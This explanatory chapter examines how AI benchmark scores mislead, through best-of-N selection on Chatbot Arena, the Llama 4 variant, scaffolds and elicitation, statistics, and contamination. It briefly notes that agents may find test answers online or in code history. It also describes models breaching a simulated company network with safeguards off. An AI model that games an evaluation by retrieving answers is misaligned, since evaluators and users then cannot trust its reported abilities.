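Late in development, a company usually has several candidate versions of its model. Suppose it tests N of them and publishes only the highest score. Suppose also that all N are equally good, with true capability C, and that each score has an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard error σ. The highest score is then C plus the largest of N errors, and its expected value is

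E[highest score] = C + m(N) × σ

where m(N) is the expected largest value among N draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Variants tested (N) | Expected excess over the true level, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A company that tests 27 equally capable variants and publishes the best score can expect that score to be about 2 standard errors too high, even if it fabricates nothing. The first few variants add most of the excess, and going from 27 to 50 adds only another quarter of a standard error. In the earlier example, a score of 75% on 100 questions had a standard error of 4.3 points. If 27 variants that would each average 75% answered separate sets of 100 such questions, the best score would be about 84% on average. If they all answered the same 100 questions, they would share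 some of their error and the excess would be smaller.

Real variants also differ in quality. If their true capabilities are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the best observed score exceeds the average variant's capability by m(N) × √(σ² + τ²) on average. A fraction τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that excess is real quality, and the rest is luck. With 27 variants and τ equal to σ, the published score would be about 2.8 standard errors above the average variant's capability. Half of that excess would reflect a better model, and the other half would tend to disappear in a retest.

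Picking the variant with the highest score is a sensible way to choose a product, but that score tends to overstate how good the variant is, because luck helped it come first. Reporting the highest score also distorts measured progress if the number of variants grows. If a company tested one variant last year and 27 this year, all equally good, it would expect an apparent gain of 2 standard errors. If it had tested 27 in both years, the effect of luck would mostly cancel out.

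### The Leaderboard Illusion

The figure of 27 comes from a study of Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a rating for each model, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests, and one rated 22 points above should win about 53%.

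For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of those models was getting fewer contests than its competitors. They therefore had a stake in the results, which they disclose.

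Singh and colleagues looked for private variants by collecting contests from January to March 2025 and asking the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all tested in March, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the Arena's vision leaderboard. They also found ten variants from Google on the main leaderboard, one from the startup Reka and none from academic labs. These attributions are approximate because models can misidentify their makers. The counts may also exaggerate how much more Meta usually tests than other companies, because it was preparing to launch Llama 4 at the time.

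Singh and colleagues simulated how much this could raise a rating, but their paper gives two different answers, a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and a gain of about 50 from 20. The formula above implies that scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points in the first case and only about 27 in the second.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which is what the formula gives for a standard error of about 5 points.

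Singh and colleagues also tested this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company can exploit the noise by publishing only the higher score. The intervals were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would gain about 22 points. LMArena is right that luck alone could not plausibly add 100 points, but a gain of 10 to 20 can still move a model past several close competitors.

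Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is about twice what chance would typically produce, so at least some of it probably reflects a real voter preference for the higher-scoring version.

### Who gets the battle data

Testing on the Arena also gives a company the prompts that visitors send to its models. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. The companies with the most data had more variants in the contests, and LMArena showed their models more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in 34% of all contests, while no Reka model ever exceeded 3.3%.

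LMArena answered that it shows the best models more often because visitors prefer them, and that every provider may submit as many variants as the site has room for. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January, more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also disputed a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave 40.9% instead. Much of that disagreement is about labels, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The paper's shares for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's number.

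Access to prompts can give developers an advantage because some prompts recur. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% came back word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model on the same amount of data and varied how much of it came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the Arena. The copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons, the copy trained on 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy trained on 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, which does not resemble the Arena, the three scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

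This is where the paper gets its claimed relative gain of "up to 112%". LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a language model, with no human votes, so it does not show a gain on the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose it because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's. But that correlation is across models trained for many purposes, and a model trained on Arena prompts might not gain as much with human voters. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can improve performance on Arena-like prompts without improving general knowledge, but not how much it would improve a model's score on the real leaderboard.

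### Llama 4

On April 5, 2025, Meta announced two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) credits Maverick with an excellent ratio of performance to cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score put the experimental version second on the leaderboard, but the Maverick that people could download was a different variant.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the chat version's contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the chat version's answers as consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised this model to appeal to human voters (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd. It placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini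 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time (Tech Edition, *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*).

A fall of 30 places is far too large to be explained by luck in selecting the best of 27. Meta had submitted a model with a different style, which voters liked. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules did not expressly forbid customised models. Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and it told The Verge that it experiments with all kinds of versions. Its sentence about the 1417 score was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the downloadable model would do so much worse.

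Meta also called Maverick the best multimodal model "in its class", citing wins over GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Because Meta defined the class, it could also choose which models to compare Maverick with. It did not mention Gemini 2.5 Pro in the announcement, though Google had released that model 11 days earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro was arguably in a different class, however, because it used extra computation to reason before answering.

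In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had not led the Llama project, so his remark is not a detailed account of what the team did. It is consistent with the use of a chat version on the Arena, but it does not identify which other scores, if any, came from special variants.

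LMArena had defended testing before release as a way to find the version people like best. The Decoder quotes LMArena's argument that helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" is "a positive thing". That is reasonable when the version voters preferred is the one released, but the released version of Maverick was a different one.

### Epoch AI's reruns

If companies often published false scores, outsiders who repeated the tests should get lower ones. Epoch AI checked this for eight models released between 2023 and 2025, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult chemistry, physics and biology questions.

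| Model | Reported score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences from Epoch's own scores was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA result, so Epoch used one from an outside tester that the company endorsed. Six of the other seven companies reported a higher score than Epoch found, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points. That could be a slight tendency to report favourable runs, or chance.

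These results make large exaggerations on this benchmark unlikely, at least for these models, but they are less informative about small exaggerations. With standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, Epoch's method would detect exaggeration by a single company only if its score was about 4 to 6 points too high. Those standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, even though Epoch and the developers used the same ones. Repeated runs on those questions could reveal smaller exaggerations.

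Even Maverick's reported GPQA score was close to Epoch's result. Its 2.8-point gap is the largest positive one in the table, but it is much smaller than the difference between second and 32nd place. There is no clear sign that the GPQA score depended on a special variant, whatever the team did for other benchmarks.

Epoch describes systematic overestimation as rare, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one benchmark and one model per company. Rerunning a benchmark also cannot show whether a company left other benchmarks out of its announcement or compared its model only with rivals that made it look good. It cannot detect leaked questions either, because they would raise Epoch's score as well as the developer's.

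### Are releases advertising?

Sceptics argue that people should read model releases as advertising, because companies spend billions on models and need customers and investors. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) call benchmarks "an important lever for marketing" and cite Llama 4 as a warning. They also point out that OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and that the funding stayed secret until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a strong score on it. Secret funding is a good reason to want an independent test, but it does not show that the score was wrong.

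The evidence mostly supports the sceptics who call reported scores advertising, if they mean that companies select true facts that flatter their models. Companies highlight tests that few others use and compare new models with old rivals, and Meta submitted a variant that users could not download. But Epoch's reruns are evidence against the idea that companies make up the numbers. Chan, who read the releases themselves, similarly considered headline claims often misleading but specific claims about benchmark performance "almost always correct". A reader can therefore put some trust in a claim that a model scored 85.7% on a named test, and much less in a claim that it is the best model in the world.

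A score that another group can reproduce is evidence of performance on that test, even if a marketing department chose to publish it. Branford and Kraft therefore go too far when they write that many highly visible benchmarks only mislead the public and exclude outsiders from decisions about AI.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites Singh and colleagues in arguing that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users, rather than how well models handle long and consequential tasks. Singh and colleagues studied private testing, data and sampling, but did not measure persuasion. Maverick is better evidence for the argument, because one model family moved 30 places when the style of its answers changed. Still, people use chatbots to read answers, so a model whose answers they like has an advantage for that purpose. Using the rating as a measure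 of general ability is an overclaim.

### Remedies

A developer can remove most of its choice over what to report by naming the benchmarks, rival models and test settings before it sees any scores, and then reporting every result. In the example with 20 benchmarks, readers would see the losses as well as the six wins. The developer could still add new tests as they appeared, if it marked them as additions. Naming a test early gives the developer time to train for it, but an outsider can guard against that by picking fresh questions after training has finished.

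Singh and colleagues recommend that leaderboards publish every variant's score permanently and limit how many variants a provider can test at once, for example to three. If the variants are equally good, luck adds about 0.85 standard errors to the best of three scores, compared with about 2 for the best of 27. Companies may not want to reveal unreleased products, but disclosing only the number of variants would still help, because readers could subtract m(N) × σ from the winning score. This would overcorrect if the variants differed in quality, so it gives a cautious estimate.

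LMArena first responded on X that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Willison was disappointed that this response skipped a point in the paper. The rule stops a company from attaching one variant's score to another, which is what made Maverick's 1417 misleading, but the published score can still be inflated by luck if the company chooses which variant to release by looking at the scores.

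New votes can correct for the luck in a model's pre-release score. LMArena updated its policy in September 2025 and now marks the score of a model it tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. If LMArena combined 3,000 votes from before release with 2,000 new ones, about three fifths of the original luck would remain in the rating. Using only the new votes would remove it entirely. The policy also commits LMArena to publishing a list of retired models and lets all providers test several variants. But LMArena still shares the results for unreleased variants only with their makers, so the public cannot tell how many variants a company tested before choosing one to release.

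## Test conditions and chance

A developer that names its benchmarks in advance and reports every result still has to decide how to run them. Two careful testers can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because they worded the prompt differently, allowed different amounts of computing, or used the model through different companies. Scores also vary by chance, even between runs with identical settings.

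### From the prompt to the server

GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions that Epoch AI used to check developers' scores, is about as simple as a benchmark gets. A tester needs only the 198 questions, four possible answers to each, and a prompt with instructions for responding. Yet Epoch AI found that four widely used testing programs each had a different prompt. Only two of the prompts included an instruction to think step by step. The default temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, was 0 in one program, 0.5 in two and 1 in the other.

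When Epoch ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, its average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch kept the same implementation. The range is therefore weak evidence that prompts matter on this benchmark, although The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents it as an effect of the configuration. Epoch thinks prompts mattered more for older models and still matter for agents.

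The scaffold has a much clearer effect. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix 500 real software problems, Epoch AI found that switching scaffolds moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, by up to 15. Two independent runs of 500 tasks would rarely differ by more than about 6 points through chance alone. A model that is capable of fixing a bug can still fail because it uses one of the scaffold's tools badly.

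Testers can run every model in the same standard scaffold, which makes the comparison cleaner. Alternatively, they can use the best product available for each model, such as Claude Code, which gives a better idea of what the strongest systems can do. Epoch warns that customising the scaffold for each model risks tuning it to the test, which would bias the score upward.

An open-weight model's score can also depend on which company hosts it. Epoch tested the Chinese model GLM-4.6 through about 15 hosts, and a chart in The Decoder's article shows scores of around 80% with two of them and below 40% with two others. Some hosts cut answers short or rejected requests that came too quickly. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, a rule it does not use for its published scores. The lowest scores therefore reflect unreliable servers more than GLM-4.6's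 knowledge of science.

Other faults are harder to notice. One intermediary did not correctly pass the reasoning setting for gpt-oss to Amazon's service, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, reports gaining 23 points on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by using its own interface instead of the standard OpenAI-style one. Hosts had more trouble with new models than with established ones, so independent tests may understate a model's ability most in the weeks after its release, when interest is highest.

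### Attempts, budgets and missing tasks

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets and how many of them have to succeed. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's figure of 62.5% for GPT-6.2 Astra on AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. To get credit for a question, Astra had to answer it correctly on all five independent attempts. Its average single-attempt accuracy is therefore at least 62.5% and could be as high as 91%, because 0.91⁵ is about 0.625. Someone comparing the 62.5% with a rival's single-attempt score of 75% could easily pick the wrong model.

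Developers also let users choose how much computing a model spends on reasoning. At its maximum setting, Claude Fable 5.2 leads an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At the lower "xhigh" setting, it ties with its rivals at 62, as Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Which ranking is more useful depends on whether the reader wants to know the most the model can do or what it can do at an acceptable price.

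Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks for technical reasons. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solves 70% of 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be from 66.8%, if it failed the missing 23, to 71.4%, if it solved them all. The missing problems might be unusually hard to run but no harder to solve, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

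Two models' scores are harder to compare when they cover different tasks. OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine that used a fallback model (IBTimes UK gives both counts). If Fable averaged half marks on the 113, full marks on the other nine would have raised its score by 3.7 points, too little to close the gap. Comparing both models on the 113 shared tasks would avoid the problem. The models also ran at different effort settings, Astra at xhigh and Fable at maximum, and that difference has no similarly simple fix.

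### GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a score of 70% does not mean that the model finished 70% of the games.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a larger gap, scoring 97.5% on an adapted setup and 49.8% on the standard one.

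Both setups give the model all the information it needs to solve a game. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses the history when the conversation gets long. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, tested the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort and published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

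| Reasoning effort | Standard setup (%) | Adapted setup (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| Xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The table shows that adding a fixed number of points cannot correct for a setup, because the adapted setup raised the score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Reasoning effort made a large difference on the standard setup and hardly any on the adapted one. OpenAI's model did not need more computing to get its higher scores, since the run at maximum effort cost about $17,000 on the adapted setup and about $26,000 on the standard one.

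The 70.3% is the right figure for comparing GPT-6.2 Astra with other companies' models under one minimal set of rules. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher under those rules, with 81.2% in Faisal's article. Astra's 100% measures what it can do with the memory features that OpenAI built for it. Comparing that score with Fable's 81.2% to conclude that Astra is better at these games would be an overclaim, because the two setups differ. Citing the 70.3% as the limit of what Astra can do would understate its ability.

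The standard setup is also a scaffold and may suit some models better than others, so the standard result is not a score of the model alone. ARC Prize defends the setup by arguing that a future AI with human-level general ability should be able to solve the games under those conditions. That is reasonable to test for, but it differs from testing what current users can get done. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

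The organisation also ran GPT-6 Astra in a third setup, where the model could write and run code. It built its own maze solvers and planners for the games. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of a model and its tools, since the people who set the human baseline had no such help.

### Weak elicitation

A few months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored only 7.8% on the same benchmark, ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, scored 0.4%. Sol's low score puzzled OpenAI's engineers because the model could beat commercial video games, so they read through its attempts to see what was going wrong. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record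 passed 175,000 characters, the setup discarded the oldest part of that too.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept Sol's reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public set of games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the settings moved Sol from far below the average tester to fairly close.

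OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the main dispute was whether ARC Prize had relied on an older type of interface that lacked some features. ARC Prize later ran GPT-6 Astra itself and found that the same kind of change produced an even larger gain, which supports OpenAI's explanation.

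Weak elicitation also distorts measured progress. The gain from Sol's official 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard setup is about 55 points. Using Astra's 99.9% from the adapted setup instead would give a gain of 92 points, 37 of which would come from changing the setup. In safety testing, a developer may mistake a low score for proof that a model cannot do something harmful. A low score is evidence of inability only if the testers tried seriously to get a higher one, for instance by reading the failed attempts, trying several scaffolds and using the settings that customers use.

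### o3 on FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it said o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, where no other model had passed 2%. In April 2025 Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the publicly released version of o3 and got about 10%.

Chance cannot plausibly explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI had used a set of 180 questions and Epoch a newer set of 290, and for tests of that size the gap is about four standard errors. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, or that the different questions might have mattered. OpenAI's presenters had said in December that the high score came from aggressive computing settings, and their chart also included a lower figure close to Epoch's later result. The public model was also different, because OpenAI had adjusted it for speed and everyday use. Some of FrontierMath's questions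 contained errors, but those would have affected both tests.

Both scores could therefore be correct. People were wrong to assume that the o3 they could buy would score 25%. The 10% score wasn't a lasting limit either, because later models passed 25%.

### A setup error in a hacking test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a test result with an unusually full account of the conditions. The test, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional research company, with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs, excluding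 one that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

The institute unintentionally gave the models a head start. According to the technical explanation quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), a router configuration error let a model fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, though it still had no login credentials.

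Several other conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The machines were running automatic protection, but no security team was watching for intruders, and one Windows security feature was off because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small, with no cloud services, and the models only had to recover a single administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

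The institute also noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might each have improved the results, and said that its tests show minimum capabilities. That is right for the task the models actually faced, because they completed it every time and better tools would not make them less able. But the results do not establish a minimum for the task the institute meant to set, because nobody knows how often the models would have got in from outside. The institute plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

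If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the router error cannot explain why the newer models did so much better. In that case, the evidence of progress between models is stronger than the evidence about what any of them could do to a real company. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar distinction. He said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, but thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British business networks on their own.

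### Standard errors

Chance affects a score even when the tester has fixed every condition. Miller gives the standard error of a score p on n questions as √(p(1 − p)/n). A score of 80% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond therefore has a standard error of about 2.8 points and a 95% confidence interval of about 74.4% to 85.6%.

The formula is unreliable for success rates near 0% or 100%, especially on small tests. It gives a standard error of zero for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs, as if the model could never fail. It is better to ask which true success rates could plausibly have produced that record. A model that succeeds 78% of the time would succeed in 12 runs in a row about one time in twenty, so a true rate of 80% or 85% is still quite possible. The model also attacked the same simulated network in all 12 runs, so the result is much weaker evidence of how it would perform against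 other networks.

Ordinary benchmarks have a milder version of this problem. A reading test might ask ten questions about each of 20 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably miss several of them. The 200 questions then carry less information than 200 unrelated ones. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for related questions. With m questions in every group and a correlation of r between answers in the same group, the ordinary standard error grows by a factor of about

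√(1 + (m − 1)r)

If r is 0.3 in the reading test, the factor is √3.7, or about 1.9. A score of 80% would then have a 95% interval of nearly 11 points either way, instead of 5.5. On some real benchmarks, Miller found clustered standard errors more than three times as large as the simple ones. Related tasks also widen the uncertainty in time horizons, which are estimates of the length of tasks a model can complete.

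### Repeated runs

Running the test again reduces only part of the uncertainty. A model's score depends on which questions the test-makers happened to pick and on how the model happened to answer them, and repetition averages out only the luck in the answers. If a tester runs each question K times, the standard error becomes

√((V + W/K)/n)

where V is the variance in the model's chance of success from one question to another, and W is the average variance in its answers to a single question.

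Suppose a model always answers 60% of GPQA Diamond correctly and has a 50% chance on each of the remaining questions. It averages 80%, with V = 0.06 and W = 0.10. One run gives an interval of 5.6 points either way. Eight runs narrow it to about 3.7 points, but no number of runs would narrow it below 3.4, because the benchmark has only 198 questions. Two runs of this model under identical conditions would differ by more than 3 points about a third of the time. Variation like this makes it hard to attribute the difference between Epoch's 74% and 80% to the prompt.

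Some testers set the temperature to zero to make repeated runs agree. Miller advises against doing this just to reduce variance. At temperature zero, a question the model normally gets right 60% of the time may become one it always gets right or always gets wrong. The runs then look more consistent, but the score may be no closer to the model's usual performance.

### Comparing two models

Two models that take the same test face the same hard questions, so much of the luck in choosing questions affects both. Miller therefore recommends a paired comparison, which subtracts one model's result from the other's on each question and then averages the differences. If SE₁ and SE₂ are the two standard errors and r is now the correlation between the models' results on the same questions, the standard error of the gap is

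√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

The margin of error on the difference between two models' scores shrinks as the models succeed and fail on more of the same questions. If one model gets 158 of 198 questions right and another gets 148, the first leads by about 5 points. If a tester ignores the fact that both models answered the same questions, the 95% interval for the lead is about 8 points either way, so the lead could easily be chance. If the models disagree on only 20 questions and the leader is right on 15 of them, the interval shrinks to 4.4 points either way, and the lead is statistically significant. If they disagree on 60 questions, which split 35 to 25, the interval is 7.6 points either way and the lead is not significant. The published scores are the same in both cases, so a reader cannot tell which case applies unless the tester releases the results for each question.

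A significant lead in the average can still depend on a few subjects. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, checked how often the higher-scoring model is better in the ways that readers might assume. The study took ten public leaderboards, in fields from language to time-series forecasting, and compared up to 20 top models on each, in every possible pair. The winner of a pair had to pass three tests:

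- its average lead had to exceed 0.2 standard deviations of the differences between tasks
- it had to win on more than 60% of the tasks
- the ranking had to survive the removal of the most favourable fifth of the tasks

In more than half of the pairs, the winner failed at least one test. On MMLU, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims to be the best usually arise. The failure rate stayed much the same whether Oh included seven of the exam's 57 subjects or all of them.

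These tests do not measure statistical significance, and a model can fail one and still be better on average. A model that is far ahead in mathematics and slightly behind in most other subjects would fail the second test, and a mathematician might rightly prefer it. But the first test is easier to pass than it sounds. With 57 subjects, a lead of 0.2 standard deviations is only about 1.5 standard errors, so on MMLU a winner that fails this test would also fail an ordinary paired test across subjects. Oh asks developers only to make claims that match their results, not to run new experiments. For example, if a model has the highest average but loses on most subjects, its developer can truthfully claim the highest average.

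## Test questions that leak into training or testing

Contamination, in which a model has access to the answers, can inflate a score even when test conditions are careful and error bars are narrow. It can happen in three ways. Training data may contain exact copies of test questions, because most benchmarks are public and developers train on text from much of the web. It may also contain paraphrases or equivalent problems, which teach the same solution. Finally, an agent may find the answer during the test, online or in the saved history of the code it is working on.

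### How much a leak adds

Suppose a share f of the test questions has leaked. A model answers fresh questions correctly with probability p and leaked ones with probability r. Its expected score is

S = (1 − f)p + f·r

If a fifth of the questions have leaked, and the model gets 50% of fresh questions and 90% of leaked ones right, its score is S = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58, compared with 0.50 if none had leaked.

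The excess is f(r − p), so it depends on how well the model would have done without the leak. The same leak would add only 0.4 points to the score of a model that gets 88% of fresh questions right. If the leaked share doubles to 40% in a year, the first model's score rises from 58% to 66% even if the model hasn't improved.

A tester who knows f and r can recover the true rate as p = (S − f·r)/(1 − f). This works only if the leaked questions are about as hard as the others and the leak does not help the model with the unleaked ones.

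### Exact copies

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of exact copies by adding them to training data. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

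Without leaked problems, the models solved almost none of the test problems. With up to ten copies of the problems in their training text, they did little better, but at around 100 copies their scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies make up about 2% of the training text, far more than a developer would be likely to include by accident.

Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, and the scores fell back to about zero. The models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics they could use elsewhere. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 also cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, because one randomly chosen wrong word can spoil the rest of a memorised solution. For models that had seen ten copies or fewer, scores fell by a factor of about 2.

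The threshold of 100 copies probably does not apply to leading models, which are far larger. In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but extra training on fresh text weakened the effect, so the threshold for leading models could be higher or lower. The small models also started with almost no mathematical ability, so the experiment could not have shown whether a capable model might learn something useful from a leaked solution.

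### Equivalent problems in Olmo 3

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for problems equivalent to test questions in the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They counted a training example as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test question. For instance, one test question requires a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a different program that does the same thing.

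Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of text, including a 1% sample of the general text from the first stage of training and all the data from the later stages. They used software to pick out the passages closest in meaning to each test question, then used a language model to judge whether those passages were duplicates. They found at least one duplicate for every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of CodeForces programming competition problems. They also tried the filters that several developers use to clean training data, but no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

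They call these figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But even a low rate of false matches could greatly inflate them. A question counts as contaminated if even one of its 100 candidates is judged a duplicate, so a judge that wrongly accepted 1% of candidates would flag 63% of questions that had no duplicates. A manual check found that the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates, although a stronger model then rechecked the pairs the judge had flagged. The MBPP result is reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

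To measure the effect on scores, the team used MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, because their search had found no duplicates of it. They generated four equivalents for each of 125 MuSR questions, mixed these 500 examples into a training set of 10,000, and tested the resulting models on 125 other MuSR questions. Olmo 3 and Qwen3.5 each scored 11.4 points higher than versions trained on clean data, and Qwen3 scored 9.9 points higher. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because the clean version got worse during training.

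A leak of this kind therefore raises p as well as r, so the formula no longer recovers p. In a separate experiment, training on equivalents of half the MuSR questions raised Olmo 3's score from 66% to about 86% on both halves. A tester who compared leaked with unleaked questions would have found no difference and might have concluded that the leak had no effect.

Ten points is not a typical figure for contamination. The rate of four duplicates per question in 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, where duplicates were especially common. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, training on equivalents barely helped, and training on one version of them lowered the score by more than 8 points. The models in these experiments had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nobody outside the leading companies can search the training data of the largest models, which may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's because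 developers increasingly generate rephrased training examples on purpose.

Openness can also make a developer look worse than its rivals. The search found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test in Olmo 3's training data, an error that the Olmo team has since fixed. Spiesberger and colleagues point out that it would be unfair to conclude that Olmo is unusually contaminated, because outsiders can't check most other models.

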